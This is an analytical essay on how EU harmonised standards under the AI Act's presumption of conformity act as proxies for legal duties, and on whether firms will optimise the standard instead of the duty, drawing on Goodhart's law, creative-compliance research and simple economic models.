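# Harmonised standards as proxies for legal duties, and the risk that firms optimise the standard

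## How a standard comes to stand for a legal duty

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes, at the European Commission's request, to support an EU law. If a firm follows the standard, authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This rule, called the presumption of conformity, has applied to toys, lifts and machinery for decades. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends it to AI.

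Two texts therefore describe what the firm has to do. The law, written by legislators, states in broad terms the result the firm must achieve, while the standard, written by a committee of experts, gives enough detail for somebody to check compliance. A compliance department will naturally work from the standard. If the committee did its job well, this is harmless and arguably the purpose of having a standard. But if the standard matches the duty only loosely, a firm can satisfy every clause and still fall short of what the law requires. The standard is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and people whose rewards depend on a proxy tend to get good at meeting it, a tendency economists call Goodhart's law.

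### From legal requirement to cited standard

Before 1985 the European Community tried to put technical detail into its directives, and progress was slow because every member state had to agree to every specification. Under the New Approach of 1985, legislation would contain only essential requirements, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about EU institutions), and harmonised standards would supply the technical detail. In 2008 the EU overhauled the surrounding rules under the name New Legislative Framework. One regulation covered how states accredit the organisations that test and certify products, and a decision set out model clauses for later product laws to copy. A 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale, is now part of the framework. The AI Act follows this pattern.

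An essential requirement lacks the detail of a specification. Article 15 of the AI Act obliges providers, the firms that develop AI systems and place them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. The article does not specify what the level must be appropriate to, how to measure it or which data to use. It contains no number and no test, so somebody has to supply them.

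The process starts when the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which may refuse it. For AI, it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it two years later with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The later request lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and providers' quality management. Its annexes require standards to contain, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for checking them. Standards must also take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and which need not include research still at an experimental stage. This rule is sensible for a mature technology, but when researchers are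 still learning to measure a property, it probably means that the committee must either standardise a related property or leave a gap in the standard.

CEN and CENELEC assigned the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, universities, public bodies and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and comment but do not draft or vote. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content, provided the procedure is lawful and the text matches the legal requirements. A finished draft goes out to public enquiry, where stakeholders can comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members.

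The Commission then assesses the resulting standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and appropriate, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources. These criteria favour whatever an outsider can verify, which is reasonable for a document with legal effects but also narrows an open-ended duty.

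The review does place some limit on which standards are accepted. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, as a way of meeting the Act's quality management duty because it rests on a different understanding of risk and has a different overall objective. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found that standards get a meaningful substantive review before approval. The Ombudsman found no maladministration but urged more openness from the standards bodies. Only one AI standard had completed the whole process by then, so her finding concerns the procedure more than its results.

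In the last step, citation, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Following the standard gives a firm no presumption of conformity until then. On the Commission's reading of the case law, citation also makes the standard part of EU law, although private bodies wrote it. A member state or the European Parliament can still object that a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

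### Article 40(1), phrase by phrase

One sentence of the Act gives citation its effect, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* reproduces the current version.

The sentence opens with "high-risk AI systems or general-purpose AI models". A system is high-risk if it is used for one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that falls under the laws in Annex I and already needs outside assessment. General-purpose models are the large models behind chatbots and AI agents.

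These systems or models must be "in conformity with harmonised standards or parts thereof". A provider can therefore follow only some clauses of a standard and still claim the benefit for whatever those clauses cover. The Commission must have published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, so a draft does not qualify, and neither does an international standard that the Commission has not cited.

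Under Article 40(1), such systems "shall be presumed" to conform, and a presumption can fail. The Commission went further than the text of the Act when it wrote, in its reply to the Ombudsman, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Legislators do use the stronger word "deemed" when they want it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, uses it in a provision on AI systems that already satisfy the EU's separate cybersecurity law.

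The presumption applies to the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 (for high-risk systems) or the obligations of Chapter V (for general-purpose models), but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If a standard covers robustness but not training data, following it creates no presumption that a firm has met its duty on training data. Each harmonised standard has a table at the back, Annex ZA, that maps its clauses to articles of the law. Under the 2025 request, the table must also list the requirements, or parts of them, that the standard leaves out.

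"Cover" can mean either that a clause deals with the same subject as an article or that anyone who follows the clause will achieve what the article requires. The mapping table in Annex ZA can establish the first, but it is no evidence for the second, which depends on what happens in practice.

EN 18286, the only AI standard with a citation so far, supports the duty in Article 17 to run a quality management system. Article 17 is in Section 3 of the chapter, but Article 40(1) attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a firm that follows EN 18286 no presumption about Article 17. The legislators evidently take a broader view, because the subparagraph they added to Article 40(2) in 2026 mentions a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together. A court is unlikely to settle the point before the duty applies.

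Without the presumption, a provider must demonstrate to the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products on sale) that its system meets the requirement. With it, the provider shows that it followed the standard, and the burden of proof shifts to public authorities "to disprove conformity", as the European Commission puts it in its published answers on AI standards. An authority that still suspects a problem must produce its own evidence, so it needs some way to examine the system.

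### Doing without the standard

Providers must meet the Act's requirements, but they can do so without using a harmonised standard. The added burden of using another method varies considerably with the kind of system.

A provider that applies no cited standards has more to document. Point 7 of Annex IV requires providers to list the cited standards they applied in their technical documentation. A provider that applied none must instead describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements and list any other standards or specifications it used. For most of the uses in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, this extra documentation is the main formal difference, because these providers assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard.

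For biometric systems, Article 43(1) also lets a provider that has applied harmonised standards choose between assessing itself and using a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products before sale. The provider must use a notified body if it has not applied the standards or has applied them only in part, or if no harmonised standard exists and the Commission has issued nothing in its place. A similar rule covers AI inside regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements of Section 2, so a quality-management standard alone is not enough.

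Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver something that departs from the request or does too little for fundamental rights. It can do so only if no citation of a standard is expected within a reasonable time. Compliance with common specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as compliance with a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so in practice a common specification sets a minimum. Before the first citation, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to write any common specifications for AI. It would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate, and in the meantime it might fill gaps with guidance.

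These rules encourage firms to follow the standard but do not require it. A provider with unusual technology may still find it cheaper to show compliance another way, particularly if no outside assessor is involved. For other providers, following the standard shortens the technical file, sometimes removes the need for an outside assessment, and leaves the authority with the burden of proving non-compliance.

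### Codes of practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, under Article 53(4) and, for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55(2). A code of practice is easy to mistake for a standard, but it is a separate instrument. The Commission has endorsed one, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

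A provider that follows the code has a recognised way to "demonstrate" compliance, but the Commission still weighs its case. A provider that follows a cited standard would start with a presumption of compliance. According to the recitals to the 2026 amendment, codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital refers to Article 54(2), apparently a slip for 55(2).) The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve these codes by implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

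Which systems the standards cover affects where any risk to AI alignment could arise. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers, users or society intend. Worry about it centres on the most capable models, which are general-purpose. Article 40(1) would permit a presumption of conformity for these models, but the 2025 request concerns only high-risk systems, so none of the standards being prepared under it would create one.

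### The timetable in December 2026

The standards are very late. The request of 23 June 2025 gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August of that year, after they had already reported significant delays under the earlier request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures their technical boards took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

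CEN and CENELEC adopted one of the requested standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Its citation took legal effect three months later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The other standards remain in draft. The request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace it if the drafts are not finished by then.

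The requirements these standards are meant to specify in detail do not bind anyone yet either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

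According to the recitals, the delay was due to missing standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, which together would have raised the cost of compliance too far. Legally, a provider can comply with Articles 9 to 15 without using a standard, but the legislators still thought it unreasonable to apply those articles before standards and similar aids were ready. This is fairly strong evidence that they expect many firms to meet their legal duties by following the standards.

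They also widened what an AI standard can do. Machinery has moved out of the main part of the Act and will get its own AI requirements under the machinery regulation. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, machines that comply with the AI Act's standards will also get a presumption of conformity under the machinery rules. The Commission must also request new standards, where appropriate, that help firms comply with the AI Act and older product laws at the same time. If a clause in one of these standards is a poor proxy for the legal duty, the error will affect every law that relies on that clause.

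### Goodhart's law and the two questions

Officials had noticed stable statistical relationships in the economy and tried to guide policy with them. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that such relationships tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

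Suppose the manager of a call centre notices that her best staff finish their calls quickly because they know the answers. She starts paying a bonus for short calls. Within weeks the average call is much shorter, partly because some staff have learned the answers and partly because others have started hanging up on callers. She can no longer rely on call length to judge who is good at the job, because it now mostly reflects who wants the bonus.

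A harmonised standard resembles the bonus scheme in that the presumption of conformity is a reward for meeting the measure. But the standard may be a much more reliable measure. Short calls were only a symptom of good service, whereas many clauses in product standards specify the cause of the result that legislators want. For example, a required guard over a saw blade protects fingers whatever the manufacturer's motives for fitting it. Goodhart's law applies where a firm can satisfy the clause without producing the result, and how often that happens will differ between clauses.

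In its 2025 standardisation request, the Commission defines accuracy as an AI system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns drafters not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one of several possible metrics. But the drafters must still choose metrics that somebody can verify, and a system can do well on these without doing its task well. For example, a recruitment system can score well on a test set and still be poor at picking people who would do the job well.

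The presumption of conformity may lead firms to aim at the standard rather than the legal duty. This might be harmless if firms that aim at the standard also fulfil the duty. The question is whether there is a compliance gap, meaning a difference between what the standard's checks show and what the duty requires, and whether that gap grows once firms have a reason to care about the checks.

The other question is whether the danger is greater when there is no independent measurement of the property, meaning a way to find out whether a firm has met the duty that does not rely on the standard's method and can contradict it. The call-centre manager can count the customers who ring again because nobody solved their problem. Lift inspectors have accident records. It is much less clear what could provide an independent measurement of an AI system's alignment.

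## The view that the standard displaces the duty

On the most pessimistic view, a compliance gap is the expected result of the presumption of conformity. A firm that follows the standard can sell its product and has little to fear from the authorities. The standard therefore becomes its real obligation, and money spent on improvements that the standard's checks do not detect seems wasted. If those checks are also the only way to measure the result, nobody outside the firm will notice the gap.

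### Why firms end up at the standard

Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that firms have little choice in practice, because the presumption of conformity reverses the burden of proof and every other route costs more. They rely on Fra.Bo, a 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, and on the 2023 opinion in which Advocate General Medina advised the court on a case about public access to standards. Medina thought no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of having to prove compliance without the standard. She also saw no realistic alternatives to harmonised standards, because the European standards bodies concentrate on writing them and nobody else has a financial reason to compete.

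This is somewhat overstated for AI, since for most Annex III systems a firm that does not follow the standard mainly has to prepare a longer technical file. But the firm may one day have to persuade an authority with that file, and its lawyers cannot promise that it will succeed. A cautious firm will pay a good deal to avoid that uncertainty.

The Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests its system under an authority's supervision before selling it, show how strongly the presumption favours the standard. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that a firm leaves the sandbox without a presumption of conformity. The firm may have spent months working through its duties with a regulator and disclosed its trade secrets, yet still be in a weaker legal position than a competitor that followed the standard. Ahern thinks some firms will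 skip the sandbox and look for the "lowest common denominator that meets the relevant metric". She cites Gornet and Maxwell for this prediction, so the two articles do not count as separate evidence.

### Keeping to the letter

Accountants and tax lawyers have long helped firms satisfy the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. McBarnet (2001), in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, drawing partly on research with Christopher Whelan, calls this creative compliance. Unlike a tax evader, the firm has a legal argument for what it did. If a court later rejects the scheme, the firm usually escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud.

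One of her examples is the orphan subsidiary. In the 1980s British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in the group accounts. Company B counted as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. A parent that wanted to hide a heavily indebted venture could therefore split B's equity equally into two classes of share, keep one class and let its bank hold the other. Each side appointed half the directors, so B met neither test. But A's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's, so A could win any vote on B's board while keeping B's debts out of its own accounts.

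The legal definition was a proxy for control, and it stopped tracking control once companies had a reason to fall outside it. Legislators replaced it in 1989 with a broader test based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by forming joint ventures split exactly 50-50 and arguing that neither partner exercised control.

British regulators also tried general principles. An accounting rule called FRS 5 told companies to report the substance of a transaction whatever its legal form. The rule took nine years and four drafts to produce. Companies' demands for guidance led to detailed examples, which some companies then treated as new rules. A review panel could also reject accounts that obeyed every specific rule but failed to give a "true and fair view". By 2001 the panel had never used this power against creative compliance. McBarnet thinks the panel feared losing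 in court, and its chairman called its powers draconian.

The EU's system has the same two layers, with essential requirements as the principles and harmonised standards as the guidance, but EU legislators also gave firms that follow the guidance a legal presumption of conformity. An authority can still rebut that presumption, which is roughly comparable to the panel's power to look past the rules. The panel's record suggests that authorities will rarely do so, though one panel in one country is thin evidence.

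Firms can also adopt procedures that only look like compliance. American employers responded to broad bans on discrimination by setting up grievance procedures, evaluation schemes and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later in the courts, where judges took the existence of a procedure as a sign that the employer had obeyed the law. They call this legal endogeneity because the regulated firms end up defining what the law means. Edelman develops the theory in *Working Law* (2016), arguing that such structures can do little to reduce discrimination. The legal scholar Ari Waldman applies the theory to privacy law and argues that impact assessments, privacy officers and paper trails can replace real protection for people's data.

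American judges came to show this deference over many years, whereas Article 40(1) prescribes a form of it from the start. EN 18286, the only AI standard with a citation, is a management-system standard. It sets procedures, roles and records for an organisation, but does not set results that a product must achieve. Article 17 requires procedures, so a firm that has them may well have met that particular duty. A problem arises if a buyer or an authority takes good procedures as a sign that the AI system is accurate or fair. Edelman and colleagues found judges making much the same inference.

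People who want more outside scrutiny of AI share the worry. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine the companies with the most capable models, and they name Goodhart's law as a risk to their own scheme. They argue that rigid criteria would invite box-ticking, while loose ones would let companies shop for a lenient auditor. An audit with a narrow scope can also let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance". They give no figures for how often this happens. Several of their remedies stop companies from preparing for the test. Auditors choose their own metrics, and companies promise not to view or train on the test questions without permission. A harmonised standard cannot adopt all of these remedies, because firms have to be able to read it, but it could prescribe a public method and keep the test data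 secret.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms that call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

The mildest variant is regressional. An imperfect measure equals the true quality plus some noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a firm trains fifty versions of a recruitment system, tests each on the same 400 past applications and sells the version with the best score. That version is probably better than average but worse than its score indicates, because part of its lead is chance. Only a perfect measure would avoid this, but the firm or an assessor can correct for it by discounting the score or testing the chosen version on new applications. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on how agents reason about a world they are part of, treats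 this variant as the easiest to overcome.

Extremal failure occurs when a score goes beyond the range in which anyone has compared it with the true quality. A committee might find that, among existing systems for reading medical scans, those least affected by small changes to the image also make the fewest mistakes in hospitals, and so write a test of resistance to small changes. A firm that pushes its score far above that of any existing system could end up with software that ignores all small changes, including small tumours. The committee's data were correct but came from ordinary systems. Testing again on similar images would not reveal the problem, because the score is genuine. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, since behaviour changes sharply at some point.

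In the causal variant, acting on the measure breaks its link with the quality. Careful firms tend to have long risk registers because they find risks and write them down. If a standard requires a long register, every firm will have one, and consultants will sell templates for producing it. An inspector then can't judge a firm's care by the length of its register, even if no firm meant to mislead anybody.

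Intent does matter in the adversarial variant, where somebody with other goals manipulates the measure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable governance of high-risk AI, mentions classifiers tuned to pass a demographic parity test while still discriminating through a stand-in for a protected trait. This test checks whether a system selects different groups at the same rate. A hiring system could select equal shares of men and women and still reject nearly all mothers by marking down applicants with gaps in employment. Gornet and Maxwell expect firms to use a simpler method and display whichever mathematical definition of fairness makes their product look fair. Many such definitions exist, and a system often cannot satisfy them all at once.

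### When a better score means a worse product

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a proxy measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If someone keeps only the candidates with the highest M, the damage to G depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people own many thousands of times the average.

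If G and the error ξ both follow a bell curve, selecting on the measure M is nearly harmless. The correlation between M and G among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If G has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, selection eventually becomes useless because M keeps rising while G stays the same. If the error follows a power law, as large fortunes roughly do, selection becomes harmful. The average G rises at first, then falls back towards what random selection would give, because the top scores belong to candidates with enormous errors. But if the tail of G is heavy enough that outstanding candidates are more common than enormous errors, the measure works well however hard one selects.

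For the harmful case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that the smallest fraction of candidates one can safely select is about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. A measure with a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call excellent, is good enough to safely pick roughly the top half. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

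A standard that half of all candidates pass selects only weakly, but a firm that trains a hundred versions of a system and keeps the best is selecting the top 1%. Selection also gets stronger when buyers compare scores. Gornet and Maxwell report that makers of face-recognition systems already compete for the best results on a benchmark run by NIST, the US standards institute.

In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how addicted users would become. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal, users' satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the true goal. The best version for that goal scored 56,539 on it.

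Apart from the simulation, the results so far assume that the error is unrelated to the true quality. Gaming probably violates this assumption, because a firm gains most from an inflated score when its product is bad. Software that recognises the test, as Volkswagen's did in its diesel cars, produces a very large error when the true quality is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst candidates have the heaviest error tails, selection can lower G without limit.

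Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence between the error and true quality. When both follow bell curves, the dependence changes little, provided true quality varies more than the error. They call this case benign because true quality keeps improving even as its correlation with the measure fades. In their other example, large errors go with low quality, and selecting on the measure drives true quality to its minimum. True quality falls faster in that example when the error has a lighter tail, so heavier tails are not always worse.

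To use these results, a regulator would have to know how the errors are distributed, which requires true values of G to compare with the scores. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can express the true goal of general-purpose AI mathematically, so nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. They also call the harmful case a plausible default, but this is closer to a guess, because the theorems cover only a handful of distributions and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles real AI systems.

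### A firm with two kinds of effort

The theorems describe choosing among candidates, but a firm can also change its product to pass a test. The presumption gives it a reason to find the cheapest change that raises its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In their model, the firm finds and changes something that affects the measure but that the regulator had overlooked, perhaps because it had never varied before.

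Suppose a firm can put in real effort, a, which improves the product in the way the law requires, and test-only effort, b, which only raises the test result. The total cost is (a² + b²)/2, so each further unit of either kind costs more than the last. The duty requires a = 10. A product meets the standard if a + gb = 10, where g is how much a unit of test-only effort raises the result, so the test can't be gamed if g is zero.

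A firm that simply met the duty would choose a = 10 and b = 0, at a cost of 50. If g = 1, both kinds of effort count equally towards passing the test, and the cheapest way to pass is a = 5 and b = 5, at a cost of 25. The firm then does only half of what the law requires. In general, it chooses a = 10/(1 + g²).

Next, let somebody measure a independently, and let k be the penalty that the firm expects for each unit by which a falls short of 10. The firm now minimises (a² + b²)/2 + k(10 − a), and it still has to pass the test. Substituting b = (10 − a)/g and setting the derivative to zero gives, for k up to 10:

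a = k + (10 − k)/(1 + g²)

With g = 1 and k = 4, the firm chooses a = 7 and b = 3. At that point, a little more real effort costs 7 per unit and saves 3 per unit in test-only effort. The net cost of 4 equals the penalty it avoids, so the firm adds no more real effort. With k = 10, it chooses a = 10 and the compliance gap closes.

| How easily firms can game the test (g) | Real effort with no penalty (k = 0) | Real effort with k = 4 |
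|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.6 |

As g grows, a falls towards k. If a test is very easy to game, the standard contributes almost nothing, and real effort depends on the independent measurement alone.

k is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the firm has to pay it, and the presumption lowers that chance. Suppose the penalty is 20 per unit of shortfall. If the firm has to prove compliance, and a firm that falls short fails to do so half the time, k is 10 and the firm meets the duty in full. If the authority has to prove the shortfall and succeeds one time in five, k is 4 and real effort drops to 7. These figures are invented, but moving the burden of proof to the authority will lower k unless the evidence is so clear that it hardly matters who has to produce it. Laufer's *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox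 of Compliance* describes a similar effect in corporate criminal law, where firms that buy just enough compliance to shift liability then have less reason to take care.

If nobody can measure a, the authority can never prove a shortfall. Then k is zero, and with g = 1 the firm stays at 5. Raising the fine makes no difference, because the firm never expects to pay it.

The model leaves out a good deal, including firms that want to meet the duty, whose behaviour McBarnet calls committed compliance. Their dislike of falling short works like an addition to k, and a firm that minds enough will choose a = 10 with no authority watching, though it still needs some way of knowing its own a. Reputation can have the same effect if customers can tell a good product from a bad one, but if they can see only the certificate, it rewards passing the test.

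Many tests also reward mostly real effort. With g = 0.1, the firm chooses a = 9.9 even without a penalty, and the requirement to fit a guard over a saw blade is presumably of this kind. Drafters can also try to reduce g. *AI Deployment Authorisation*, for example, proposes separate thresholds, so that high accuracy cannot make up for poor human control. Nobody knows yet how large g will be for the AI Act's standards, because most of them are still drafts.

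### Whether firms ever aimed at the duty

A defender of standards can object that a = 10 is the wrong comparison, because before any standard existed firms were already aiming at something narrower than the duty, either what an inspector was likely to check or what a court had last punished. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, supports this from the other side of the argument. From years of interviews with bankers, lawyers and regulators, she concludes that banks would have looked for a way round the rules on risk however regulators had framed them.

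The model supports the objection up to a point. Without a standard, the firm faces only the expected penalty and chooses a = k. If k is 4 and stays there when a standard with g = 1 is introduced, real effort rises from 4 to 7. Real effort falls only if the presumption that comes with the standard lowers k by enough. If k drops from 8 to 4, for example, real effort falls from 8 to 7. But if k was 3, real effort rises to 5 even if the presumption removes the penalty entirely.

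Displacement does harm, then, only if the bare duty had some force, and it may have had more than the number of prosecutions indicates. McBarnet quotes David Tweedie, who had recently chaired Britain's Accounting Standards Board, comparing his principle-based rules to a cross-eyed javelin thrower who might not win but would keep the crowd alert. A firm that cannot predict when the regulator will act may stay well within the law, whereas under a detailed standard with a presumption attached it can see what is safe. McBarnet also notes that the fear fades if the regulator never acts.

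If nobody can measure a property, the bare duty probably had little force either, unless authorities were willing to treat a firm's lack of proof as a breach. If the duty had little force, k was close to zero all along, and the standard raises real effort from almost nothing to 5. The harm then comes from what other people believe. Before the standard, a hospital buying an AI system knew it had no good evidence of safety, and it might have kept a doctor checking the results. Afterwards, the system has been through the standard's tests and carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product complies with EU law. Gornet and Maxwell report that consumers often mistake this mark for a guarantee of quality. If the hospital makes the same mistake, it will treat the system as though a were 10 and may reassign the doctor.

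## The view that the standard makes the duty enforceable

Defenders of harmonised standards agree that an authority can seldom prove a breach of a broadly worded duty, and they say this is why a standard is needed. Until someone settles what the duty requires, careless firms can ignore it, and firms that try to comply can't show that they have. Defenders think a published standard helps with both problems enough to justify some gap between its clauses and the law. The Commission and the standards bodies hold this view, but so do many small firms and some of the campaigners who want authorities to enforce the AI Act.

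### What an inspector can ask for

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to take "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks of a high-risk system, so that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Suppose an inspector visits a twelve-person company that sells software for screening job applications. She thinks the company has tested too little for discrimination, but its founder thinks the testing was appropriate. Article 9 doesn't settle the disagreement. To take action, her authority has to decide for itself what counts as appropriate testing and defend that decision in court, and an inspector in another member state may accept the same tests.

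If a company claims to follow a standard, an inspector can start by asking whether it wrote down what would count as a pass before it ran the tests, whether someone else can repeat them, and who approved the results and whether that happened before the first sale. Checking this takes an afternoon and doesn't require a theory of discrimination testing. A company that has no answers cannot rely on the presumption of conformity and has to persuade the inspector in some other way that it complies.

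The work that a standard saves authorities matters if they are short of staff. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil-society groups in September and October 2025. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, expected a de facto moratorium on enforcement because authorities would lack the staff to bring cases. Michael Kolain, who heads policy at a German digital-rights centre and has worked in standardisation, said that programmers know what to do with a standard, but "if you just tell them, 'Here is the law,' they don't".

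The researchers chose their interviewees for variety, and none of them had yet worked with a finished AI standard. The German AI Association supported the study. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but weak evidence of how common they are.

According to CEN-CENELEC, EN 18286 gives companies a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, and harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into engineering practice. A firm can know before it sells a product what will satisfy the authorities, and its engineers can build that into their work. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, went further in its interview with Hacker and colleagues. It wanted authorities to start enforcing only when standards and regulatory sandboxes are fully in place.

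This view goes too far, because the duty has some content even without a standard. The public draft of EN 18286, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the essential requirements as written to support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues (2026) reason from the duty alone. They apply the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 to AI agents, which can call other software to send emails or make payments. They argue that any adequate reading of the requirement must address how the system's design limits the agent's permissions. An authority could make the same argument without a standard, but it would need expert staff and a good deal of time. The more modest claim, that standards make checking easier and more uniform, therefore still holds.

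### Raising the weakest firms

Defenders prefer to compare a firm that follows the standard with existing firms, many of which do very little, rather than with one that meets the duty in full, as critics do. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment-technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that firms that take the Act seriously spend heavily on it while others "simply ignore it because there are no enforcement authorities yet".

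In the model where a firm divides its work between real effort and test-only effort, suppose there are ten firms and the duty requires real effort of 10. Eight firms have little fear of the law because their expected penalty, k, is only 1 per unit of shortfall. Without a standard, their real effort is 1. The other two firms have a k of 8 and make a real effort of 8, so the average is 2.4. Now suppose there is a standard that firms can game fairly easily (g = 1), and the presumption halves every firm's k. Real effort rises to 5.25 in the eight careless firms and falls to 7 in the two careful ones, which raises the average to 5.6.

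In this example, the critics are right about the two careful firms and the defenders are right about the average. Whether the average rises or falls depends on the mix of careful and careless firms. With nine careful firms and one careless firm, it falls slightly, from 7.3 to 6.8. Nobody has measured the mix among AI providers, but the interviews suggest that careless firms are not rare.

The interviews also give defenders a reply to David Tweedie, who compared an unpredictable regulator to a javelin thrower who keeps everyone alert. Several interviewees described companies that limit or avoid high-risk AI because they can't tell what the law will require, while others postpone compliance until someone is there to check. Uncertainty seems to deter the more cautious firms without making the others comply. This is not quite a fair test of Tweedie's idea, though, because he had in mind a regulator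 who occasionally enforces the rules.

The calculation also assumes that the eight careless firms adopt the standard. A firm that ignores a law backed by fines can ignore a voluntary standard too. The standard will raise the minimum level of conduct only if an authority closely questions firms that haven't adopted it, or if customers refuse to buy from them.

### What small firms gain and what they pay

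Customers are already asking about the AI Act, but they don't know what to ask for. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical-software company Tiplu, described tenders requiring a product that "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". A small supplier can't prove that, and the customer can't check it. Hacker and colleagues found that buyers in this position turn to large, established vendors, which they assume are compliant. An interviewee at the forklift maker Jungheinrich thought Adobe and Microsoft offered a solid basis and saw major deficits among smaller vendors.

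Buyers also use a vendor's size as a proxy for compliance. It may be a fair one on average, but the twelve-person recruitment company can do nothing to score better on it. If the buyer asked for EN 18286 in the tender instead, the company could meet the request. This is probably the best argument small firms have for standards, and it partly answers the worry about Goodhart's law, because buyers who lack one proxy will use another.

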